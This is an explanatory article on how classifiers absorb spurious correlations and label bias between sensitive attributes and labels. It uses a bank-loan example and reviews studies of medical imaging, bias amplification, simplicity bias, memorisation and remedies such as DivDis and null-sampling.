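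Hu and colleagues also tested the idea on simulated data in which the correlation between the tasks changed after training. Training on both tasks instead of one raised training accuracy from 93.1% to 93.6% but lowered validation accuracy from 90.6% to 88.2%. Irrelevant features accounted for 25% of the network's sensitivity, up from 13%. They add that a small training set can lead a classifier to use such features by chance, even when the labels are uncorrelated.

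In the bank's model, a woman with a high enough score still gets a loan, because 2t can outweigh any fixed shift. That is not possible if the evidence for the label is limited in strength. In one simulation in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, the intended feature matched the label 75% of the time. The unintended feature matched it 95% of the time in one part of the training data and 70% in the other, or 82.5% overall if the parts are equally large. The two features then contribute 1.10 and 1.55 to the log-odds, so whenever they disagree, the prediction follows the unintended one.

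The best classifier for that training set therefore ignores the intended feature, even though the correlation is far from perfect. In the test data, the unintended feature matched the label only 10% of the time, and a classifier trained in the ordinary way scored 9.9%. One trained with a method designed to rely on features with a stable link to the label scored 74.9%.

### How clearly do real inputs reveal the group?

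Subgroup separability, the ease with which a model can predict the group from the inputs, varies widely. Jones and colleagues measured it by training classifiers to predict sex, age group, and race or skin type in five medical image datasets. They scored them by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

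| Dataset | Type of image | Sex | Age (under 60 or not) | Race or skin type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAPILA | Back of the eye | 0.642 | 0.812 | – |
| HAM10000 | Skin | 0.723 | 0.803 | – |
| Fitzpatrick17k | Skin | – | – | 0.891 |
| CheXpert | Chest X-ray | 0.980 | 0.920 | 0.936 |
| MIMIC | Chest X-ray | 0.986 | 0.930 | 0.951 |

Tables of personal data also differ in how well the other fields reveal the sensitive attribute. Fabris and colleagues found that sex seemed easier to infer from the other fields in Adult, even without "relationship", than sex in the credit card data or race in COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending. A classifier trained on Adult should therefore absorb more of the correlation at the same agreement rate.

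For each of the eleven pairs of dataset and attribute, Jones and colleagues then relabelled a random 25% of the sick patients in one group as healthy. They trained ten disease classifiers on the altered labels and ten on the original ones, and tested all of them on the original labels. The relabelling creates a much weaker correlation than the bank's. If half of each group were sick, the recorded rates would be 50% and 37.5%, a gap of 0.125.

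In the five pairs with an AUC below 0.9, the altered labels caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy in either group. At higher AUCs, the mislabelled group lost more accuracy, while the other group was mostly unharmed. The exception was sex in MIMIC, where the other group's accuracy also fell significantly. The researchers suspect that the network had learned a separate rule for each sex, and so had fewer examples to learn each one from.

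These results fit the theory, but the eleven pairs can't isolate the effect of separability. All six pairs above 0.9 come from chest X-rays, and all five below it come from images of skin or eyes, so the disease, the type of image and the dataset size changed along with the separability. PAPILA, which supplies two of the five low-separability pairs, is also the smallest dataset, so harm there would be harder to detect.

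### Why low separability protects

When the inputs contain little information about group membership, p(s | x) is close to the group's overall share of the population for everyone. The model then has to apply the same average of the two groups' rules to members of both. Correct labels in one group dilute the errors in the other group's labels.

Suppose that half the patients whose scans look a certain way belong to the mislabelled group, and that a share P of the patients in each group are really sick. The network diagnoses disease when the probability it learns is above 0.5. If it can recognise the group, it learns a probability of 0.75P for that group and P for the other, so it wrongly clears the mislabelled group's patients when P is between 0.50 and 0.67. If it can't, it learns 0.875P for both groups and wrongly clears patients in both, but only when P is between 0.50 and 0.57.

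Low separability therefore protects against unequal treatment more reliably than against error. If most of the training set is mislabelled, there are few correct labels to offset the false ones. Jones and colleagues point out that comparing the groups would not reveal the problem, because performance would fall for both.

Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, tested this with a single task and dataset, which avoids comparing X-rays with photographs of skin. Their networks classified breast tissue in mammograms as dense or not dense. The researchers divided the patients into three groups, either by the manufacturer of the machine or at random. A network could tell the manufacturer groups apart perfectly but could not tell the random groups apart at all. In one group at a time, the researchers relabelled 30% of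 the patients in the less extreme of the two dense categories as not dense.

Mislabelling Fujifilm's images, only 2.7% of the dataset, lowered the true positive rate for Fujifilm from 0.923 to 0.750. The rates for the other two manufacturers fell by less than 0.01. Mislabelling one of the random groups did far less harm, even though each was a third of the dataset and had roughly twelve times as many images as Fujifilm's. No group's rate fell by more than 0.006.

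That protection depended on correct validation labels. The researchers set the threshold for a positive prediction so that the network wrongly flagged 10% of the negative images in a validation set. If the validation labels contain the same errors as the training labels, some correctly flagged dense images count as false alarms, and the threshold rises. With these faulty labels, the true positive rates of all three random groups fell to about 0.83. When the researchers mislabelled images from Hologic machines, which made up 89% of the dataset, and used faulty validation labels, Hologic's rate fell from 0.915 to 0.518. The groups here were machines, not people, but the mechanism requires only that the network can recognise the group.

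*When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) applies similar reasoning to the number of training examples from each group. It proposes that balance between groups matters when a model represents them differently, because the model then needs enough examples of each.

### From information in the inputs to information in the network

Separability describes how much a network could learn about the group from the images, and training affects how much it retains. Jones and colleagues froze their disease classifiers and retrained only the last layer to predict the group. Networks trained on altered labels encoded more about the group when it was easier to predict from their images. Networks trained on the original labels showed no significant relationship between separability and how much they encoded.

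*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) reports a similar pattern in networks that outline parts of celebrities' faces. As the researchers increased the label bias from none to the maximum, men and women became easier to separate in the networks' internal features. The silhouette score, which measures how distinct two clusters are, rose from 0.137 to 0.536. Men's and women's faces already differed, but the networks represented those differences more strongly when they helped predict the biased labels.

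Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, found that disease classifiers encoded a lot of information about age, race and sex even when the labels had not been deliberately changed. Among chest X-ray models trained with different settings, those that encoded more of this information tended to have larger gaps between the groups' error rates, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.82 in the five reported combinations of diagnosis and attribute. But they caution that a network may encode an attribute without using it in its predictions.

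## Why does training often favour the attribute over the intended concept?

The best predictor for a training set uses the attribute only as far as it adds to the other evidence, but trained networks can rely on it much more heavily. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) trained a network on generated images to tell whether a small red square was dark or bright. The brightness of the background gave the right answer in 98% of the 800 training images. Apart from some mild noise, the square itself gives the right answer every time, so the best predictor would have almost no use for the background. The trained network classified all 800 training images correctly, but scored only 51.1% on test images split equally among the four combinations of square and background brightness, and 1.8% on the worst combination.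 Delzer and Bender concluded from its decision boundary that the network "disregards the causal feature entirely".

Training starts from random weights and changes them in many small steps, each of which reduces the current error a little. A feature that is easy to extract reduces the error sooner than one that requires many coordinated changes, so networks tend to learn simple features first. Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias. Once a network has learned an easy attribute, it already gets most of the training examples right, so little error remains to drive further learning. A large network can then memorise the few exceptions.

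### Measuring bias amplification

Bias amplification occurs when a classifier's predictions differ more between groups than the labels do. In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) studied it in image datasets where they could set the correlation. They used Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (photographs of objects and animals). They randomly labelled half the classes in each dataset positive and the other half negative, and averaged their results over 20 such assignments.

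The researchers created the two groups by inverting some of the images, as in a photographic negative. Inversion has no causal link to what an image shows, and it is easy to recognise. A network trained to detect it was right on 100% of Fashion MNIST images and 96% of CIFAR-100 images. They inverted positive images with probability 1/2 − ε and negative ones with probability 1/2 + ε, and defined the strength of the bias as 2ε. If S = 1 means "not inverted", the label and S agree at a rate of 1/2 + ε, and their correlation ρ is 2ε. The bank's agreement rate of 0.9 corresponds to ε = 0.4.

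Hall and colleagues took their measure from earlier work by Wang and Russakovsky. It is directional, because it concerns the effect of the attribute on the predicted label and not the reverse. For each group s and label y, let

Δ(s, y) = Pr(Ŷ = y | S = s) − Pr(Y = y | S = s)

and let b(s, y) be 1 if that group and label occur together more often than they would by chance, and 0 otherwise. The measure averages Δ over all combinations and reverses its sign where b is 0:

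BiasAmp = 1/(number of groups × number of labels) · Σ [b(s, y) · Δ(s, y) − (1 − b(s, y)) · Δ(s, y)]

With two groups and two labels, BiasAmp is half the difference between the demographic disparity of the predictions and that of the labels. The bank's labels have a disparity of 0.8 and the group rule's predictions have a disparity of 1.0, so the rule's BiasAmp is 0.1. A value of 0 means the predictions are as biased as the labels, not that they are unbiased.

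We can also write the measure in terms of errors. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), which examines automated scoring of students who are learning English, breaks a similar measure down this way. Amplification arises there when the model gives undeserved high scores mostly to the other students and undeserved low scores mostly to the learners. At the bank, the corresponding errors are accepting uncreditworthy men and rejecting creditworthy women, which are the two possible errors on conflicting examples. Errors on aligned examples have the opposite effect. When the groups are equally large,

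BiasAmp = (errors on conflicting examples − errors on aligned examples) / all test examples

Hall and colleagues drew their test images from the same distribution as their training images, so when the data were fully biased (ε = 1/2), the test set contained no conflicting examples. BiasAmp then equals minus the error rate, so it can't be positive. It was zero on Fashion MNIST, where a network can always tell whether an image is inverted, and negative on CIFAR-100, where the researchers suspect that the network sometimes failed to recognise the inversion. Neither result means that the network relied less on the attribute.

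The best predictor can amplify a correlation, so a positive BiasAmp doesn't prove that training has gone wrong, either. The bank's best pair of cut-offs classified 98% of aligned and 46% of conflicting applicants correctly, which gives a BiasAmp of about 0.04. An imperfect classifier that ignores the attribute will dampen the correlation. The single cut-off that ignored sex was right for 84% of both groups and has a BiasAmp of about −0.13.

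### When do networks amplify the correlation?

At intermediate values of ε, the networks consistently amplified the bias. Amplification generally grew with ε until the bias was almost complete, and it peaked at a lower ε on CIFAR-100 than on Fashion MNIST. Amplification has to fall eventually, because it can't exceed the share of conflicting examples in the test set.

To study capacity, Hall and colleagues varied the depth of a CIFAR-100 network from 8 to 110 layers, its width from 4 to 64 channels in the first layer, and the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. In all three experiments, amplification was lowest at intermediate capacity and rose towards both extremes. They suggest that a small network relies on inversion because it can extract only easy features, while a large one can extract both easy and hard features and uses inversion to make its predictions more confident.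 Very large networks are also often overconfident, but the link between overconfidence and amplification was weak.

Accuracy was highest at a weight decay of 0.00019 and amplification was lowest at 0.00052, so a developer may have to give up some accuracy to reduce amplification. Accuracy also rose with depth and width over the whole range, while amplification did not keep falling.

Training-set size had a less regular effect. The researchers trained on between 10% and 100% of the CIFAR-100 images and kept the number of weight updates constant. Amplification was lower for very small and very large training sets than for those in between. The researchers think the networks trained on very small sets learned accidental patterns in the few images and failed to learn the correlation. Those networks were also the least accurate, so their lower amplification was of little benefit. The researchers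 attribute the decline at larger sizes to more accurate modelling of the data.

The clearest evidence about training itself comes from Hall and colleagues, who tracked 50 networks as they trained on CIFAR-100 with ε = 0.3, an agreement rate of 0.8. Accuracy on aligned images rose very quickly, while accuracy on conflicting images started very low and climbed much more slowly. Amplification was therefore strongest early in training. It declined as the networks learned to recognise the objects, then rose slightly near the end, after the researchers had made the training steps smaller.

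They then swapped the two roles, so that the networks had to classify whether an image was inverted and the object determined the group. The networks now dampened the bias early in training, but most of the dampening disappeared later. Both experiments used the same kind of images, so the order of learning seems to depend on which feature is easier to learn, not on which one the developer wants.

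In a final experiment, the researchers controlled the difficulty directly by overlaying two CIFAR-10 photographs. One determined the label and the other determined the group, and a parameter η set how visible each was:

image = η · group image + (1 − η) · class image

When η was low and the group image was faint, the networks dampened the bias. Amplification began to rise once η passed 0.5, when the group image became more visible than the class image, and it became positive at larger values. Hall and colleagues conclude that amplification occurs mainly when the group is easier to recognise than the class.

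The changes over time are better evidence than the overlay experiment that networks differ from the best predictor. The best predictor for a fixed dataset is the same at every stage of training, so a network that relies on inversion early and on objects later must have relied on inversion too much at first. The overlay experiment alone doesn't show a difference, because the best predictor would also rely more on the group image as the class image faded.

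How much a network relies on a sensitive attribute depends partly on whether the attribute is easier to detect than the class. A patient's sex may be almost perfectly predictable from a chest X-ray, but a network is less likely to rely on sex if the disease is even easier to detect. To compare the two, a developer would have to train a model to predict the sensitive attribute, which many developers want to avoid.

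All these experiments used images with binary labels and two artificial groups. *Position* (2026), which calls for more research on training dynamics, notes that no studies yet quantitatively connect imbalances in training data to a model's biases across the full pipeline. It gives the example of a developer who wants an image generator to show women in a profession in proportion to their share of its workforce. Nobody can yet tell the developer what share of the training images should show women.

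### Why the easy feature comes first

In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) derive a condition under which a network learns the attribute faster than the concept. They split each input into a part that carries the label and a part that carries the attribute, and they split the network into two matching subnetworks whose outputs are added. Labels and attributes are each +1 or −1. The strengths β_c (concept) and β_s (attribute) determine how quickly each subnetwork's output responds to training.

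At the start, the network's average output is 0, which means a probability of 0.5 for either label. On average, every example therefore pulls equally hard towards its own label. In the concept's subnetwork, all these pulls agree. In the attribute's subnetwork, the aligned examples pull one way and the conflicting ones pull the other way. If α is the agreement rate, the net pull is α − (1 − α), or 2α − 1, so the two outputs initially grow at these speeds:

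concept: β_c / 2

attribute: β_s(2α − 1) / 2

The network learns the attribute faster than the concept if β_s(2α − 1) > β_c. When the margins are even, 2α − 1 is the correlation ρ. For the attribute to be learned faster, it must be more than 1.25 times as strong as the concept at the bank's agreement rate of α = 0.9, and more than five times as strong at α = 0.6.

For an aligned example, the score for the correct label grows at the sum of the two speeds. For a conflicting example, it grows at the speed of the concept minus that of the attribute. With β_c = 1, β_s = 2 and α = 0.9, these rates are 1.3 and −0.3, so the network initially gets worse at classifying creditworthy women, even though the training set includes correctly labelled examples of them.

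The proof covers only an initial period of unspecified length. It also assumes each feature is equally strong in every example, and it uses the neural tangent kernel regime, an approximation for extremely wide networks in which the network's internal features barely change during training. Fazla and Hashemi found similar behaviour in an ordinary network trained on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. For land birds on land, the network's response to the background alone converged much faster than its response to the bird alone.

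As a network becomes confident about the aligned examples, they contribute less to each update and the conflicting examples contribute more. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove that this shift can come too late to correct the network's early reliance on the attribute.

In their model, each input has d coordinates with values of +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two coordinates differ, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). Neither coordinate alone carries any information about the label, so the network has to combine them. The third coordinate is a shortcut that equals the label in a fraction 1 − λ of examples. The remaining coordinates are noise. The network has two layers and learns by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which calculates each step from a fresh random batch of examples.

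1. In a very short first phase, each neuron's weight on the shortcut takes the same sign as the neuron's effect on the output.
2. The weights on the shortcut then grow exponentially. The weights on the XOR feature can grow at a similar proportional rate, but they get a much smaller initial push, by a factor of about √d. By the end of this phase, the network predicts from the shortcut alone on typical inputs.
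3. For most of training, the shortcut's weights keep growing, but more slowly. The network now classifies the aligned examples with a wide margin, so they produce very small updates, and the XOR feature hardly grows at all.

By the end of training, accuracy approaches 100% on aligned examples and 0% on conflicting ones as d increases. This happens even when the network has about as much data as it would need to learn XOR without the shortcut.

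The theorem requires λ to be much smaller than 1/log(d), so the share of conflicting examples has to shrink towards zero as the number of input coordinates d grows. The analysis of the first two phases also holds for a fixed λ, but the third phase can end differently. In simulations with 100 coordinates and enough conflicting examples, several neurons learned the XOR feature after about 500 steps. Other neurons kept the shortcut, so the network learned the concept without forgetting the attribute.

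For a fixed λ, LaBonte and Muthukumar also analyse a simplified model of a single neuron. Before it learns the concept, its score for the shortcut settles at log((1 − λ)/λ), which is the optimal log-odds shift for an attribute that the inputs fully reveal. The concept then grows exponentially at the rate

R = 2λ(1 − λ) · log((1 − λ)/λ)

until it overtakes the shortcut. The table gives this rate and the time to overtake if the concept's weight starts at 0.01. Time here is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

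| Agreement rate | Growth rate of the concept | Time to overtake |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 13 |
| 0.99 | 0.091 | 59 |
| 0.999 | 0.014 | 404 |

In this simplified model, the classifier always comes to favour the concept eventually, but a developer who stops training at time 50 would get very different classifiers at agreement rates of 0.9 and 0.99. The model leaves out the interactions between neurons, and its inputs are far simpler than photographs or loan applications. It also assumes an unlimited supply of new examples, so the network can't get the conflicting ones right by memorising them.

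### Memorising the exceptions

Large networks can often fit every example in their training set. *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized* (Behnia, Wang and Thrampoulidis, 2022) describes how a linear classifier with far more features than training examples can classify all the conflicting training examples correctly but misclassify new ones, because its decision boundary lies too close to those it was trained on.

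Gradient descent on such data leads to the classifier with the widest margin, which has the smallest sum of squared weights that still gives every training example a score of at least 1 for its correct label. Suppose the bank's file contains a repayment score that averages +5 for creditworthy applicants and −5 for the others, and a feature that averages +10 for men and −10 for women. Both have a variance of 1. The file also contains 10,000 irrelevant details about each applicant, which we assume for simplicity don't overlap between applicants.

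The repayment score alone can classify almost everyone correctly. But the classifier can also classify a single applicant correctly by putting tiny weights on that person's 10,000 details. Doing this for 50 conflicting applicants takes a smaller sum of squared weights than relying on repayment for everyone. The classifier with the widest margin therefore combines sex, repayment and memorised details.

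| | 450 aligned, 50 conflicting | 250 aligned, 250 conflicting |
|---|---|---|
| Score, training examples | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average score, new aligned applicants | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Average score, new conflicting applicants | −0.05 | 0.56 |
| Accuracy, new conflicting applicants | 33% | over 99.9% |

The memorised details are useless for classifying new applicants. With the bank's data, the classifier gets all 50 conflicting applicants in the file right but only about a third of new ones. The best predictor would get nearly all the new ones right, so the classifier relies on sex much more than the correlation justifies.

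Delzer and Bender observed the same contrast in neural networks. They trained one network on each of several small datasets. Each dataset had an agreement rate of 0.98 and eight training images in each conflicting cell.

| What the network had to recognise | Correlated attribute | Accuracy in worst cell, training | Accuracy in worst cell, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | Brightness of the background | 100% | 1.8% |
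| Smile | Opacity of a watermark | 12.5% | 7.3% |
| Cancer in a tissue sample | Colour cast of the hospital's images | 100% | 9.2% |
| Blond hair | Gender | 100% | 38.2% |

Three of the four networks fitted every conflicting training image but still did badly on new ones. The fourth, trained on smiles, got many of its conflicting training images wrong, so the fault can occur without memorisation. When a network does memorise these images, however, the fault doesn't show in its training accuracy.

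The correlation with gender did the least damage. Delzer and Bender attribute this to gender's complexity, since a network has to combine cues such as beards, make-up and the shape of the chin to recognise it. That fits simplicity bias, but blond hair may also be easier to recognise than a smile or cancer, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations. The results also come from a single network per dataset. The researchers kept the version of each network with the highest validation accuracy. Because the validation images had the same correlation as the training images, this favours versions that use the shortcut.

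### Disparities without a correlation

Training can also increase a disparity between groups when the label and the attribute are uncorrelated. Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, use the term for a different quantity from the one that Hall and colleagues measured. They compare the gap in test error between two groups under one shared model with the gap under two separate models, each trained on one group:

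amplification = (error gap with one shared model) / (error gap with separate models)

A value above 1 means that sharing a model widens the gap. If separate models have errors of 0.10 and 0.15 and a shared model has errors of 0.10 and 0.20, the value is 2. The value does not measure which group the model accepts more often.

Subramonian and colleagues derive the expected errors for ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large weights. They apply it to inputs passed through a random projection, whose size stands in for the size of a network. The features follow normal distributions, and the groups can differ in the variance of their features, the noise in their labels and the rule linking features to labels. The formulas apply in the limit where the numbers of examples, features and parameters all grow in proportion.

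In this model, amplification can occur even when the groups are equally large and there is no spurious correlation. With more parameters than examples, amplification generally increases with training time and then levels off. With fewer, a shared model generally narrows the gap. Hall and colleagues found that amplification is strongest early in training, which seems to conflict with this result, but they gave their networks an easy attribute to learn first that was correlated with the label. The theory has no such attribute in this case and measures a different gap.

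Subramonian and colleagues also trained a network on red and green digits, with colour unrelated to the label. They flipped 5% of the training labels for red digits and 25% for green ones. Separate models for the two colours had quite different error rates, but a single model trained on both performed about equally well on each, because the cleaner red labels helped it classify green digits.

The theory is exact only for its simplified model, which represents training time by varying the penalty on large weights. Subramonian and colleagues note that random-feature models often can't learn even a single neuron of the type used in ordinary networks, so amplification may work differently there. But their results suggest that a bank could remove the correlation between sex and creditworthiness from its training data and still get a classifier that makes more mistakes for one sex than the other.

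## What happens when the label and the attribute coincide completely?

Suppose the bank's file contains only 250 creditworthy men and 250 uncreditworthy women. The agreement rate Pr(Y = S) is 1, and both conflicting cells are empty.

| | Men (S = 1) | Women (S = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Creditworthy (Y = 1) | 250 | 0 |
| Not creditworthy (Y = 0) | 0 | 250 |

A training file with no creditworthy women can still come from a population that includes some. If one applicant in 1,000 is conflicting, a random sample of 500 has a 61% chance of containing none. If one in 100 is, the chance is 0.7%.

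Let f be any classifier and ℓ any measure of how wrong a prediction is. Every record i has yᵢ = sᵢ, so

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), sᵢ)

The left side is f's average error in predicting creditworthiness, and the right side is its average error in predicting sex. The two are equal for every f. They are also equal on held-back records with the same complete correlation, so validation can't show whether f has learned to predict creditworthiness or sex. *Predicting is not Understanding*, a 2022 paper on image classifiers, reaches a similar but more general conclusion, that developers can't use accuracy on data like the training set to identify the model that will work on different data unless they make further assumptions.

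The training procedure receives only the inputs and a column of ones and zeros. A second bank that wanted to sort applicants by sex would supply exactly the same column, and with the same random seed it would get the same classifier. But in deployment, a creditworthy woman has Y = 1 and S = 0, so any prediction about her is right for one bank and wrong for the other. Among conflicting applicants, therefore,

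accuracy at predicting Y + accuracy at predicting S = 1

A procedure that gets 90% of these applicants right for the first bank gets 10% right for the second, so no procedure can get more than 50% right for both. A procedure that succeeds for the first bank does so because of something outside the records, such as an assumption built into the training method.

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes the problem using the ε-optimal set, which contains every classifier whose error on data like the training set is at most ε. Any two of these classifiers disagree on at most a fraction 2ε of such data, but they may disagree about every person in deployment whose label and attribute don't match. When the correlation is complete and the inputs fully reveal the attribute, the set includes the classifier that predicts from the attribute alone, even at ε = 0.

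### Why reweighting fails, and what one conflicting example changes

Many remedies for spurious correlations give extra weight to examples in which the label and the attribute disagree, but here there are no such examples. Weighting the errors on the remaining records keeps both sides of the equation above equal. Lee and colleagues tried two of these methods, Group DRO and JTT, on a version of the Waterbirds photographs from which they had removed every land bird on water and every water bird on land. Worst-group accuracy was 47.1% with Group DRO and 26.5% with JTT, both below the 50% that guessing would give.

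Splitting the training data doesn't help either. Some methods divide it into parts and look for a rule that holds in all of them, assuming that a spurious link will vary from part to part. Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?*, prove that these methods fail if some spurious feature predicts the label equally well in every part. Under complete correlation, sex predicts the label perfectly in every part, however the bank divides its file.

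One creditworthy woman in the file would break the equality, because the group rule would misclassify her and the label rule wouldn't. The bank could then give her record as much weight as it likes. At an agreement rate of 0.999, more data from the same source keeps adding evidence for the label rule, whereas at a rate of 1 no amount of data would provide any.

A few conflicting examples may not be enough to distinguish the label from the attribute. A large network can memorise them, and some may be clerical errors. If the label column actually recorded sex but 1% of its entries were wrong, a file of 500 records would contain about five apparent exceptions.

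### One missing cell

When the label and the attribute coincide completely, two of their four combinations have no examples. Perhaps more often, a dataset lacks only one combination, because one group appears with only one outcome. Suppose the bank's data contains 125 creditworthy men, 125 uncreditworthy men and 250 uncreditworthy women, but no creditworthy women. The agreement rate is then 0.75 and the correlation is 0.58.

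The group rule now misclassifies 125 men, so it doesn't fit the file. But the label rule makes no mistakes, and neither does a rule that accepts creditworthy men and rejects all women. The classifier can learn to recognize creditworthy men, but the bank can't tell from the file whether it will apply the same standard to women. The classifier's accuracy may look excellent both overall and on men.

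In *Addressing Missing Sources with Adversarial Support-Matching* (2022), Kehrenberg, Bartlett and colleagues tested this case with handwritten twos and fours coloured green or purple. They removed all purple fours from the training set. Classifiers trained in the ordinary way or with one of three robustness methods did no better than chance on purple digits, even though the training set still contained green twos and fours.

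If the training data contains no women, the label can't be correlated with sex in that data. The classifier may still fail on women, but that would be because it was trained without any examples of them.

### Which concept does the classifier learn?

The equation shows that each classifier does equally well at both tasks, but some classifiers can still do better than others. ERM selects the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data, which may be one that combines evidence of sex with evidence of creditworthiness.

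In the earlier model, the repayment score t adds 2t to the log-odds that an applicant is creditworthy. At an agreement rate of 1, clues that give a probability q that the applicant is a man add log(q/(1 − q)). If q is 0.95 for half the applicants and 0.05 for the others, the classifier accepts the first group when t is above −1.47 and the second when t is above 1.47. In a deployment population where sex and creditworthiness are unrelated, it accepts 96% of creditworthy men and 35% of creditworthy women. This disparity is severe, but the classifier does more than predict sex, since it accepts only 4% of uncreditworthy women.

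In an experiment with gender, the classifier also learned a mixture of the label and the sensitive attribute. In *Null-sampling for Interpretable and Fair Representations*, Kehrenberg, Bartlett and colleagues (2020) trained an ordinary network to recognise smiles in photographs from CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity images. They used a training subset in which smiling and gender coincided completely. On test images without this restriction, the network was 61% accurate, and its acceptance rates for men and women differed by 0.63. A classifier that predicted from gender alone would have had a gap of 1 and an accuracy near 50%.

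The true positive rates differed by 0.70 between genders, and the true negative rates by 0.64. If the four test cells had been equally large, the acceptance rate would have differed by about 67 percentage points between genders on average, and by about 22 between expressions. Because expression still had some effect, "conflate" can overstate what the network has learned, although it fairly describes the training data, in which the two concepts are interchangeable.

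Lee and colleagues' ordinary network had a worst-group accuracy of 7.0% on the completely correlated Waterbirds images, so it mostly followed the background. On a CelebA task where wavy hair coincided with high cheekbones, however, worst-group accuracy was 71.9%, so the network must have relied substantially on the hair.

These differences fit the preference for easy features, but chance matters too. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) examined five copies of the language model BERT, pretrained with different random seeds and then each trained 20 separate times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Reliance on shortcuts, such as the number of words the sentences share, varied with the seed in both stages of training, even though the correlation in the training data was incomplete. Validation accuracy predicted this reliance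 poorly.

Pretraining can also make some concepts easier to learn than others. In 2026, *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* trained a language model on passages in which two properties coincided completely. When every passage was either Spanish code or English prose, the model learned to distinguish Spanish from English rather than code from prose. The study tested 663 pairs drawn from 37 properties, each with the correlation in both directions, and gave each property a single strength score, like a chess rating. Scores fitted without a given pair predicted which of its two properties the model would learn 92.4% of the time.

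The order sometimes depended on how the attributes were paired. When confident passages were happy and hedged ones were sad, the model learned mood, but when the pairing was reversed, it learned confidence. An AI system did much of the work on this study. Its human author thinks at least one conclusion is probably wrong but is about 80% confident that the overall account is right. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports a similar effect in restaurant reviews. After the researchers filtered out every exception, a language model learned to predict a positive review whenever the text mentioned ambiance.

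### Training two classifiers to disagree

A developer who can't tell which concept a network will learn can try to make it learn both and choose between them afterwards. Diversify and Disambiguate (DivDis) takes this approach. It needs a few labels, as well as unlabelled examples from the deployment population, where the two concepts do not always coincide.

The network has a shared body and two or more output layers, called heads. In the first stage, training minimises the sum of three terms:

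1. Each head's error on the labelled training data.
2. The mutual information between the heads' predictions on the unlabelled data, which is zero when one head's prediction reveals nothing about the other's.
3. A penalty that keeps each head's share of positive predictions near an expected value, so that no head gives everyone the same answer.

Suppose the bank has 400 unlabelled applications, 100 from each cell. If both heads follow the group rule, their predictions always match and the mutual information is log 2, or 0.69. If one follows the group rule and the other the label rule, all four combinations of predictions are equally common and the mutual information is 0. Lee and colleagues aim for independence rather than making the heads disagree as often as possible, because a head that reversed the other's predictions would always disagree with it while using the same features.

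The developer can't tell from unlabelled data which head is right, since both banks in the earlier example would have the same pool of applications. In the second stage, the developer therefore labels the examples on which the heads disagree most and keeps the head that gets most of them right. If the bank's heads have learned the two rules perfectly, one creditworthy woman is enough to choose between them. Lee and colleagues used 16 labels in most experiments. They also suggest looking at which parts of an image each head relies on. This requires no new labels, but it does require a person who knows the intended concept.

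Developers often choose to label the examples about which a single model is least certain. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) argues that this fails under spurious correlations, because the model is often confidently wrong about examples that conflict with the correlation and uncertain about others that it already gets right. A model using the bank's group rule might reject a creditworthy woman with complete confidence. If a second head accepts her, the developer has a reason to check her label.

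Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on completely correlated versions of Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. They kept only the training examples that fit each dataset's usual correlation and left the test data unchanged. MultiNLI is a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and its contradictions tend to contain words such as "no" and "never". The table gives worst-group accuracy.

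| Label | Completely correlated attribute | ERM | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water bird or land bird | Background | 7.0% | 47.1% | 82.4% |
| Mouth slightly open | Lipstick | 57.0% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
| Attractive | Smiling | 41.1% | 61.3% | 68.5% |
| Wavy hair | High cheekbones | 71.9% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
| Heavy make-up | Big lips | 23.0% | 21.7% | 73.5% |
| Relation between sentences | Negation words | 22.8% | 39.8% | 71.5% |

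On Waterbirds, an ordinary ensemble of two networks scored 34.8%. Using the same few labels to choose the better of two independently trained networks raised this only to 36.0%. DivDis's improvement to 82.4% therefore depended on training the heads to differ. DivDis also did better with 4 labelled deployment images than two methods that trained further on 128.

None of the four CelebA tasks uses gender as the attribute, although wearing lipstick is closely correlated with gender. DivDis also did worse than ordinary training (ERM) on wavy hair, the task that ERM handled best. ERM and Group DRO had no access to the unlabelled images, so the table doesn't compare the methods on equal terms.

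More concepts make the problem harder. Lee and colleagues also built images from four smaller pictures, all completely correlated with the label. With four heads, DivDis recognised the digit 99.4% of the time. Its best head for the photograph of an object was right only 53.4% of the time, which is barely above chance and well below the estimated upper limit of 68.7%.

DivDis also brought only a small gain on chest X-rays with a naturally occurring shortcut. Many patients with a collapsed lung already have a chest drain, so a network can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. On patients without a drain, DivDis raised the AUC from 0.717 to 0.737.

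### Removing the attribute with a second dataset

Null-sampling, Kehrenberg and colleagues' 2020 method, requires different extra information, namely a second dataset that resembles the deployment population and records the sensitive attribute but not the label. A bank could use data on recent applicants whose sex it knows, without waiting to see who repays. In this dataset, the attribute and the unrecorded label should be roughly unrelated.

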